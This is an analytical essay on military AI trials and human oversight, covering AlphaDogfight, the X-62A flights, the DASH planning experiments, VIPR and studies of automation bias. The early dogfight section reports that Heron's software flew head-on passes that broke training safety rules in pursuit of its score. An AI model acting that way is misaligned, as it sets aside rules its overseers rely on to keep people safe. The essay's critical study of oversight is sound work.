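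The simulator gave the software several advantages. It supplied the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor errors, while Banger had to follow the fight through a virtual-reality headset. The software could act 50 times a second. Banger was spared the discomfort of hard turns, but he also couldn't feel the forces that pilots use to judge them, so the trial didn't show how the software would do against a pilot who could.

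The fighters also had no guns. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, which gives 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000. Pope and colleagues put the cone's width at 2 degrees, about 105 feet at its far end, while Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes a 1-degree cone. A real gunner has to aim ahead of a moving target and can run out of ammunition, but a program in the simulator did damage for as long as it kept its nose on an opponent within range.

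One commentator credited Heron's software with "superhuman aiming ability" but added that the trials were not definitive and covered one specific scenario (Breaking Defense, 2020). The software, which had no life to lose in a collision, also flew straight at its opponent in passes that would have broken the rules for training flights, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. In the fifth fight, Banger tried to escape by turning hard, but this only delayed his defeat.

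The 5–0 score reflects perfect information, steadier aim and greater risk-taking as well as faster decisions. Kendall attributed the difference to time, comparing a pilot's few tenths of a second with a microsecond for the AI. He was talking about later DARPA work, but the AlphaDogfight simulator took one command every 20,000 microseconds, which is still 15 times faster than a pilot who needs 0.3 seconds. Rerunning the fights with every software command delayed by 0.3 seconds could show how much this matters. If the software still won 5–0, reaction speed was not the main reason it won.

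### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022 DARPA and the Air Force put AI in control of a real fighter, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL each flew their own software against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. The team had planned to fly small-scale aircraft first but skipped that phase, which saved a year or more. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems and "some differences" from the simulations.

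The team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. So many changes, nearly 5,000 lines per flight, suggest that the engineers learned a lot from flying. They also mean that the flights did not all test the same version of the software.

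That September the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, in what officials called the first dogfight between AI and a human pilot in real aircraft. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision, which is the time the FAA's table gives for a pilot just to see an object and recognise it as an aircraft.

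Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI, but they never had to during the dogfights. With 1.1 seconds left, however, a safety pilot could have done little about a sudden wrong turn. Safety in those passes depended on the team's work before take-off, including the gradual build-up and the rules it had trained the software to follow. The rules covered collision avoidance, limits on how the aircraft may fly, and the training rules that Heron's software would have broken in 2020. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon as saying that the team had to invent ways to test whether the software complied, because formal methods of proving it did not yet exist.

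A reckless program won a trophy in the simulator, but nobody would let it near a crewed jet. The team had to make the software safer before they could learn anything about how well it fought. This is fairly good evidence that military work on fast AI can also produce assurance research.

When DefenseScoop published its article in April 2024, the Pentagon had not told it who won the dogfights. Kendall had said in December that in DARPA's tests of crewed against uncrewed combat the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not make clear whether he meant simulations or flights. Neither DefenseScoop nor Kohler gives the number of dogfights or describes the mistakes that led to the software changes. There may be good reasons for secrecy, since a rival would want to know how the software loses. But outsiders can conclude only that the AI flew close to another aircraft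 without an accident, not that it fights better than a pilot.

Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 mph. The ride showed that he trusted the safety arrangements, but it adds little to the test flights as evidence about combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose contributors include an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors, face uncooperative opponents or enemy interference, or fly missions other than air-to-air combat.

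### Uncrewed wingmen and longer distances

Both CCA prototypes began flying in 2025, the YFQ-42A in August and the YFQ-44A on 31 October. Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* that Anduril delayed the YFQ-44A's first flight so that its own software could fly it from the start, with nobody using a stick and throttle from the ground. The company expected this to speed up later testing.

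A year later an F-22 pilot gave orders to a YFQ-44A drone in flight. The Air Force did not say what manoeuvres or simulated combat tasks the drone carried out, or whose software it used, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. In November Shield AI announced that its Hivemind software had carried out the F-22 pilot's orders. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reported the company's claim of "two firsts" in three weeks, this test and the formation flight of 26 October. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft flew in formation or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

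Shield AI is competing to supply the CCA's software, so it has a commercial reason to announce successes but not orders that the drone misunderstood. The flights are still progress. To judge the software's reliability, one would need to know how many orders the pilot gave and how many the drone carried out as he intended.

In July 2026 DARPA announced that AI was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, under a programme called VENOM. A pilot on board can switch between manual and AI control. The converted aircraft will test software for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which covers fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors to find each other. By September, mock dogfights by AI had become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

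In a long-range fight, the software loses most of the advantages it had in 2020. DARPA's *AIR* lists "previously avoided" problems, among them real sensors, larger battles, deception, and uncertain knowledge of both the enemy and one's own side. Fast reactions also matter less. Two fighters approaching head-on from 40 nautical miles apart have over two minutes before they meet, so reacting 0.3 seconds sooner makes almost no difference. It is harder to work out whether a radar contact is an enemy, a decoy or an airliner.

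The CCA that the Air Force is buying will probably do much of their fighting at these distances, so AlphaDogfight may be the trial least relevant to them, though it had the clearest score. Nearly six years after Heron's win, and a month after the Air Force ordered the aircraft, James Valpiani, who ran AIR until July, said in DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether people can trust it.

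### The DASH planning experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies had a short time to build planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with those of its own staff. After DASH-1, in the summer, it said AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

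DASH-2 addressed the narrow question of which available weapon system should attack a given target. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write their software. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 320 seconds per plan for people and 0.8 seconds for the AI tools, a roughly 400-fold difference.

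Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Choosing an infrared sensor on a cloudy day might not be caught as quickly as sending a tank on an air mission.

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, people and software tools had to produce complete plans. Some tasks were familiar, such as planning an air strike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own bases had been damaged. Others were more unusual, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal. People took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one. The Air Force judged 48% of the people's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% of the best tool's, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer.

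Henley also wrote the official account of DASH-2, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Read beside the two Breaking Defense articles, hers leave out quite a lot:

| | Air Force articles | Breaking Defense |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 accuracy | On par with people | Some plans unusable, with subtle errors |
| DASH-2's two-week deadline | Makes the result more impressive | Left no time for all the "checks and balances" |
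| DASH-3's best tool | 97% valid | 97% valid, after its makers had reworked the data |
| DASH-3's human planners | 48% valid | 48% valid, on problems outside their normal training |
| Readiness after DASH-3 | A good starting point for planners | None of the six companies' tools ready for use |

Air Force officers freely gave the caveats in the right-hand column when reporters asked. The two accounts of DASH-2 can also both be true, because people make mistakes too, and a tool that errs as often as a tired planner still produces unusable plans. But someone who read only the official articles would overestimate the tools.

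### Is 97% against 48% a fair comparison?

The Air Force judged which plans were valid. It knows what a workable plan looks like, but it also ran the experiment and wants the project to succeed. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports the criteria, the number of plans, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Knowing this could have made them more lenient or harsher toward the machines' plans.

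The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is for people in general. Picking the best of several tools inflates the score, because the top scorer is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose seven tools each get 80% of their plans right in the long run. If each makes 20 plans, the top scorer will get about 91% on average, though it is no better than the others. But luck can't explain the whole result. If the seven tools were no better than the people, at 48%, the top score would be only about 63% on average.

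A buyer who can choose one tool and ignore the rest can reasonably look at the best score, provided that the tool repeats it on new problems. That score doesn't support the broader claim that AI plans better than people. To support that claim, the Air Force would have to publish the average tool's score or compare the best tool with the best human team.

Conditions favoured the machines in other ways. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. The people had to work from memory, under deliberate pressure, and often forgot what they had read. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people were also working with unclassified stand-ins for the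 data they normally use.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, described one advantage by saying "The computer does not forget." A searchable database has the same advantage, but DASH-3 did not test a group of planners who had one. If planners with a well-organised database had scored 80%, most of the gap would have been a matter of looking things up, and the Air Force could close it with much simpler software.

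However, real wars do present staff with unfamiliar problems and too much to read, so a test in which planners knew every missile by heart would also have been unrealistic. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat stressed people at an unfamiliar task. It is weaker evidence about experienced staff doing routine work, or about a tool that receives messy data five minutes before a plan is due.

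The two accounts also suggest that "valid" is a modest standard. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a foundation to build on. She may have been describing tools other than the best one. If not, a plan could be valid and still need a good deal of work.

### The time it takes to check a plan

Claude concluded from DASH-2 that people would have to check the machine's plans "for the foreseeable future". The software made ten plans in 8 seconds, while people took 16 minutes to write three, so it produced its batch 120 times faster. If one officer needed a minute to check each of the software's plans, the total would rise to 10 minutes and 8 seconds. The software would then be only about 1.6 times faster, although it would still offer more choice.

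A minute may well be too short to find a subtle error. If each check takes more than about 95 seconds, producing and checking the machine's ten plans takes longer than the 16 minutes people needed for their three, assuming the people's plans need no separate check. At three minutes each, checking the ten plans takes half an hour.

Two of the DASH-2 companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at a minute each would take an officer 100 hours. For ten plans generated in 8 seconds, checking at that rate would take 10 minutes. Cutting the generation time to 1 second would save 7 seconds, whereas a display that let the officer check each plan in 30 seconds would save 5 minutes. Research on how people check plans would therefore help users far more than further research on speed.

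One remedy is for the software to rank its plans and show the officer only the top three, which take 3 minutes to check. But then nobody sees the other seven, and the software may rank plans by something the commander cares little about. The three plans can also share the same mistake. One DASH-2 tool gave valid recommendations 70% of the time. If its errors were independent, all three plans on a shortlist would be bad 2.7% of the time. If the errors all came from one source, such as a wrong weather forecast, all three would be bad 30% of the time.

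The officer could also stop at the first plan that passes, which takes about a minute and a half on average with a 70% tool. This saves the most time but gives up the choice between plans, which Ohlund presents as a main benefit of the software.

Separate software could also check the plans before the officer does and reject any in which an aircraft runs out of fuel or a missile can't reach its target. Suppose that three of ten plans are bad, and the checker catches 80% of bad plans but wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. On average it passes about seven plans, of which one in twelve is still bad. The officer saves nearly 3 minutes but still has to review the plans that pass.

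Automated checks work best when engineers can write the limit as a formula. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a good example, software called Guardrails that testers flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It uses control barrier functions, which limit how fast an aircraft may approach a boundary based on the distance left. In a simplified version, a jet might be allowed to descend each second by at most a tenth of its height above a safety floor. It could descend at 500 feet a second when it was 5,000 feet above the floor, at 100 feet a second when it was 1,000 feet above, and not at all at the floor. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to break the limits. A person was flying each time, so the tests did not cover an AI pilot.

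Nobody can write such a formula for whether a plan serves the commander's purpose. A checker also misses whatever its developers forgot, and it fails along with the planning tool if both use the same wrong data. Weather, for example, caused the kind of error that Claude described after DASH-2, but the DASH-3 simulation still didn't fully include it, and staff had to announce closed airfields and delays by hand.

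A third remedy is to have more people check the plans. Ten officers could check ten plans in a minute, but an air force that bought software to reduce its planners' workload may not have ten officers available.

Even with perfect checking, the effect on a whole operation may be small. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If all the steps took equally long and software made this one instant, planning would take about 8% less time. The steps surely differ in length, and the Air Force hopes to automate others, but it has not shown that generating courses of action was the slow step.

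### What the trials reward

The AlphaDogfight simulator rewarded damage to the opponent. DASH-2 measured speed, the number of options and their quality. Companies build for the score, and neither trial scored how well the software helped a person notice its errors. Claude acknowledged the effect of the two-week deadline and said that a tool for real use would take longer to build. An early experiment can reasonably skip safeguards, but officials risk choosing a product, or a whole approach, based on results obtained without them.

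The Air Force could measure some of what is missing with little extra work. In the next DASH, it could insert ten plans with known faults into each tool's output and count how many the officers catch. A tool whose plans are 90% valid could be safer than one whose plans are 97% valid if officers catch nearly all of the first tool's faulty plans but miss the second's. Out of 100 plans from each tool, one bad plan would get through if officers caught nine of the first tool's ten, compared with three if they caught none of the second tool's.

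Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH-2. Henley reports their finding that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre, but gives no figures for how well the people did their part. She also reports that operators in DASH-3 trusted the tools more as the experiment went on, which is good only if the tools were reliable enough to justify that trust.

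### VIPR, a copilot that watches the pilot

Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted AlphaDogfight, has also built software to help pilots. Its Virtual Intelligent Peer-Reasoning agent, or VIPR, tracks threats and what the pilot has noticed. APL's *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat* describes a prototype that took three years to develop, largely with the laboratory's own money.

If a pilot is chasing one enemy while a second approaches from behind, one part of VIPR, a network trained to represent what pilots observe, believe and decide, estimates that he hasn't seen the second aircraft. Another part predicts where both enemies will go. A third allows the number of aircraft to change during the fight, since an ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs. VIPR then warns the pilot about the second aircraft, but not about the one he is already watching. It can also fly his jet to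 save his life, or control several uncrewed wingmen under his direction.

The Pilot's Associate of the 1980s tried to infer the pilot's goal from a diagram that engineers had drawn. VIPR learns to do this from data, which may make it better suited to situations nobody listed in advance, but it carries much the same risks. If it wrongly infers that the pilot has seen a second enemy, it gives no warning, and he may take the silence to mean that nothing is there. Warning him about everything would avoid this but add to the overload the system was supposed to reduce.

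VIPR is closer to human oversight than AlphaDogfight's software because it is meant to give the pilot a better understanding of the situation before he decides. The military argument for it is still speed. APL's article opens with a government commission's warning about enemies "operating at machine speeds" and argues that people should therefore stay in control with better tools. Kendall shared that worry but concluded that people who intervene will lose.

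So far there is little evidence that VIPR works. It has run only in simulation, and when APL published its article the team was still preparing a formal evaluation with pilots. John Winder, who co-leads the project and isn't a pilot, said he survives perhaps eight seconds in the simulator without VIPR but wins with it. Since VIPR can fly the aircraft by itself, his wins might show only that the software flies well. In a proper evaluation, trained pilots would fly the same fights with and without VIPR's warnings, and some of the warnings would be deliberately wrong.

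## Experiments and surveys on people

Researchers have given people deliberately wrong advice about aircraft in on-screen experiments. These experiments can't show how a pilot would behave in combat, but they do measure how often a person with a few seconds to look accepts a machine's mistake, which Kendall and Claude could only give opinions about.

### The West Point experiment

The most relevant experiment took place in May 2025 at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory international relations course, and 45% of those invited took part, for a very small amount of course credit.

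All participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then classified ten pictures, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden.

In most rounds, after the person answered, a supposed team member gave its own identification, and the person could keep or change the first answer. In the other rounds, no advice came and the first answer stood. The survey described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The researchers had decided at random whether the advice would be right.

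Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias when a cadet switched from a correct answer to an algorithm's wrong one. For example, a cadet might correctly call an aircraft friendly, then change the answer after reading that a well-tested algorithm had identified it as an enemy. The researchers counted algorithm aversion when the algorithm was right and the cadet did not switch to its answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
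|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

### How the rates were counted

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could make the error of following wrong advice in them. Excluding them leaves about 258 rounds for the cadets and 796 for the public. The cadets followed wrong advice in 7.8% of these rounds (20 errors), and the public did in 18.0% (143 errors).

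The regression similarly uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. It estimates 8.3% for cadets (margin of error 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Almost all of the difference between the two pairs of figures therefore comes from which rounds they include. The higher pair is the better guide to how people respond to a machine's mistake.

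The 8.3% rate of automation bias understates how much bad advice would get past the cadets, because it leaves out rounds in which the advice changed nothing. A cadet who misidentifies an aircraft and then sees the algorithm make the same mistake has no reason to change the answer. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds. If they did equally well under time pressure, then out of 100 wrong recommendations, about 23 would match a mistake the cadet had already made, and about 8 more would lead a cadet to abandon a correct answer. The cadets would reject the other 69, though the true number is probably lower because the practice rounds had no time limit.

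The 45% figure for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues counted aversion in 229 of them. Cadets who were usually right in practice can't have disagreed with correct advice that often, so in most of the 229 rounds the cadet probably already had the right answer and kept it. With the same 77% accuracy, the cadets' first answers would have matched the advice in about 199 of the 258 rounds. They would have needed correcting in the other 59, and would have rejected the correction in about 30 of those.

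This is only a rough estimate, but it means the near-identical 45% figures can't show that cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms. They also don't establish the paper's conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The distinction matters because rejecting a correct machine can also kill people, as it did when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

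### Why the cadets did better

The gap in automation bias is too large to put down to chance. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain it, but acknowledge that their data can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored 0.41 on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, compared with 0.25 for the public.

But that index did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for which group people belonged to. So being a West Point cadet in 2025 seems to have mattered, possibly for reasons other than knowledge of AI.

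The survey's date may have affected its results, because chatbots that confidently make things up became familiar between 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person has learned little about AI since. The first point is fair about the task, but three years of exposure to chatbots could have made anyone readier to doubt a computer. Repeating the survey with the public now would show how much the date matters.

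Skill is another possible explanation. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice that might be right more often than they are. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, since someone who guesses will get at least three right half the time. Cadets may also have tried harder at a military task than people filling in an online survey.

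None of the future officers in the experiment was flying an aircraft, listening to a radio or being shot at. Seven seconds is also a long time compared with the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes, though it is shorter than the FAA's 12.5 seconds for avoiding a collision. The experiment is decent evidence that future officers don't automatically accept what software tells them when they can see enough to check it, but how they would perform in combat is still unknown.

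### Missed warnings and reliable machines

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias using simulated flight tasks. The bias leads people either to act on a machine's wrong advice or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

The West Point experiment tested only whether people acted on wrong advice. When no advice arrived, people had no chance to reconsider, so the experiment could not show whether a lack of advice misled them. For a cockpit aid such as VIPR, which gives no warning when it calculates that the pilot has seen a threat, a missed warning may be the greater danger. To test for that, an experiment would have to give people a monitoring task, let the aid miss some events and count how many of those events people noticed on their own.

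The experiment also gave participants no time to get used to a reliable machine, because the advice was wrong about half the time and each person saw at most ten recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A pilot whose software has been right for six months may therefore check it less carefully than the cadets did. The more accurate aid can still be safer overall because it makes fewer mistakes, but the person watching it then adds less protection than a rule requiring human approval implies.

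### Knowledge, difficulty and time

The 702 members of the public came from a survey of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to judge it about right.

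The results had roughly that shape. After AI advice, people with the least AI background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. But these figures include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure reliance rather than automation bias. The most knowledgeable group also relied on the AI less than the group that Horowitz and Kahn describe as averse to it, so the curve alone can't show that 20% was too little reliance and 16% about right.

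Among people who did worst in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's corrections, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This is some evidence that knowledge helps people judge advice, at least when they are poor at the task themselves.

People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after advice from an algorithm and 4 after advice from an analyst. Haste may not explain the increase, because the harder rounds combined a shorter time limit with better-hidden features, and either could have made people less sure of themselves. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to measure the effect of time pressure, because they thought earlier research had settled that it increases automation bias. The time limit applied to identifying the aircraft, and it is unclear whether people also had to hurry when deciding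 what to do with the advice.

An experiment on fast advice could show pilots the same picture and vary only the time they have to respond. While flying a simulator, they could get 3, 10 or 60 seconds, chosen at random, to accept or reject an identification. If they accepted as many wrong identifications at 60 seconds as at 3, there would be much less reason to worry that speed weakens oversight. If they accepted sharply more below a certain time limit, an air force would know which decisions a pilot can't usefully approve.

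### Targeting decisions by Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, examined how people decide whether to approve an air strike or similar attack, and found that military personnel were more sceptical of software than of people. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team built a close copy of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

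*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when a strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends.

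The evidence he describes for that criticism is useful but narrower than it seems, because it compares software with human advisers. If officers approved 80% of strikes recommended by people and 70% of those recommended by software, when only half of each were justified, they would trust the software less than the people but still approve too many of its strikes. Closing the gap would therefore be an improvement only if the additional strikes they approved were justified. According to the study, the explanations made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which is more useful for oversight than a higher approval rate.

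West Point cadets, by contrast, treated the two sources almost alike, changing their answers 6.5% of the time for an algorithm and 6.1% for an analyst. The studies may differ because the cadets were labelling pictures, where a mistake harms nobody, while the Israeli participants were considering whether people should die. Other research has found that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. Shereshevsky warns that his team's Israeli research is a single study with clear limits.

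Shereshevsky worries more about volume. In his illustration, a human team might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while software finds 50 a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each would need more than eight hours to get through one day's list. He says this concern rests on theory, not data. Researchers could test it by measuring whether officers make the fiftieth decision of a shift as carefully as the first.

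### What officers say about trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach many future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes the survey, a conjoint experiment in which each officer read several descriptions of an AI technology that the Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the system's precision, its degree of autonomy, who regulates it and how many civilians are killed. The officers rated their trust in each system from 1 to 5.

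This method can show which features matter to officers without asking them directly. If officers give higher average ratings to descriptions with a human partly in control than to otherwise similar ones without, partial human control raises trust. Officers also find it harder to give the answer that looks best, because many features change at once.

The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose and left people some control. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success, and international regulation increased their trust. This suggests that military people don't see oversight only as an obstacle, so Hegseth's January strategy, with its list of "blockers", is a poor guide to what senior officers want. Lushenko's earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming people with machines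 in such a war.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, found that officers can support using weapons they don't trust, which he called a serious problem. Orders may partly explain this, since Lushenko notes that officers may have no choice about adopting AI if political leaders and their superiors tell them to. Military competition could then put a system into service despite the private doubts of the people who will run it.

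The West Point results are another reason not to rely on stated trust to predict behaviour. Cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, but the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. The trust score did not predict this error in the regression either. Beliefs about AI's accuracy fitted the behaviour better, as the public on balance agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets leaned slightly towards disagreeing. In the larger survey, however, people with higher general trust were more ready to change their answers, so attitudes do have some relevance.

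Attitudes to uncrewed aircraft also depend on the situation. Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. This could be a problem for the CCA programme, whose uncrewed jets are meant to take risks in place of pilots, because people on the ground may want a pilot overhead when the risk is highest. None of these surveys sampled fighter pilots or AI researchers as a group, so they can't show how willing pilots are to hand over the controls or whether engineers avoid military projects on principle.

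### Remedies

Kahn and colleagues favour training as the remedy, and their results are encouraging. But the experiment did not randomly assign people to West Point or an ordinary university, so it did not test the training itself. An academy could do that cheaply by giving a randomly chosen half of a class a course on how AI fails, then testing everyone with the same aircraft. Even if the course worked, it might reduce only one of the two errors, since learning to doubt bad advice is different from learning to accept good advice.

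Both aircraft experiments randomly varied what people were told about how well tested the adviser was. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in training. Among the 702 members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Across all 9,000 adults, the description made a difference of less than two percentage points, and it mattered mostly to people who already trusted AI.

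Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as "extensively tested" was as likely to be wrong as the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is sensible when the claim comes from an independent test office, but less so when it comes from a company selling the software. A pilot also can't tell from a label describing the whole system which of today's identifications is doubtful. An accurate confidence figure beside each identification might help, but neither experiment included one.

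In the Israeli study, explanations made people less averse to software. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In a cockpit, a long explanation would also use up time the pilot needs to check the advice.

The same review found that the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. Kahn and colleagues give no figures for how many errors such designs prevent. People also need a way to check the output. In the harder aircraft rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so even a careful person could not confirm the answer, and requiring a check would not have helped.

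In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Participants then designed displays to help with this, but the workshops did not measure whether the displays would help people catch more errors. A military planner with dozens of machine-made plans to check has a similar job, though marking tests is very different from combat.

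Participants in the aircraft experiments had to identify each aircraft before seeing the advice. This may have reduced automation bias, since they had an answer of their own to defend. In the Project Overwatch flight, the pilot's display showed the software's identification without requiring the pilot to make one first. Asking the pilot to go first might prevent some mistakes, but it would use up seconds that the software is supposed to save. A further experiment could show half the participants the advice before they identify the aircraft and the other half afterward, and measure how many wrong identifications those extra seconds prevent.

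## Military systems in use

Crews at war have long used computers to help tell friendly and civilian aircraft from enemy ones, a version of the West Point task, and some of their mistakes have killed people. An accident inquiry can separate what the machine did from what people did with it, and from what officials and contractors had decided years before, though it can't vary one thing at a time as an experiment does.

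### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They had only about four minutes between when the plane appeared on radar and when they decided to fire. The ship fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

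The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and could automatically match weapons to them. Its data on the airliner were correct. Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral William Crowe first told the public that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 mph, outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

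The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed on. Crowe said that the crew were under severe stress and that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out an attack.

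*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines the earlier design of the display. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of the system. In the mid-1970s he pushed for a display that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left this out, so operators had to work out the change themselves during combat by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours.

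Nobody is certain why the crew said "descending". Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and in one reconstruction it automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have heard, correctly, that it was descending. An operator may instead have read out the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

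The right fix depends on which account is true. Jaffe's indicator would have helped an operator who confused distance with altitude. But if track number 4474 had moved to a different aircraft, the indicator would have made matters worse by confirming that 4474 was descending. The crew would have needed an alert that the number had moved.

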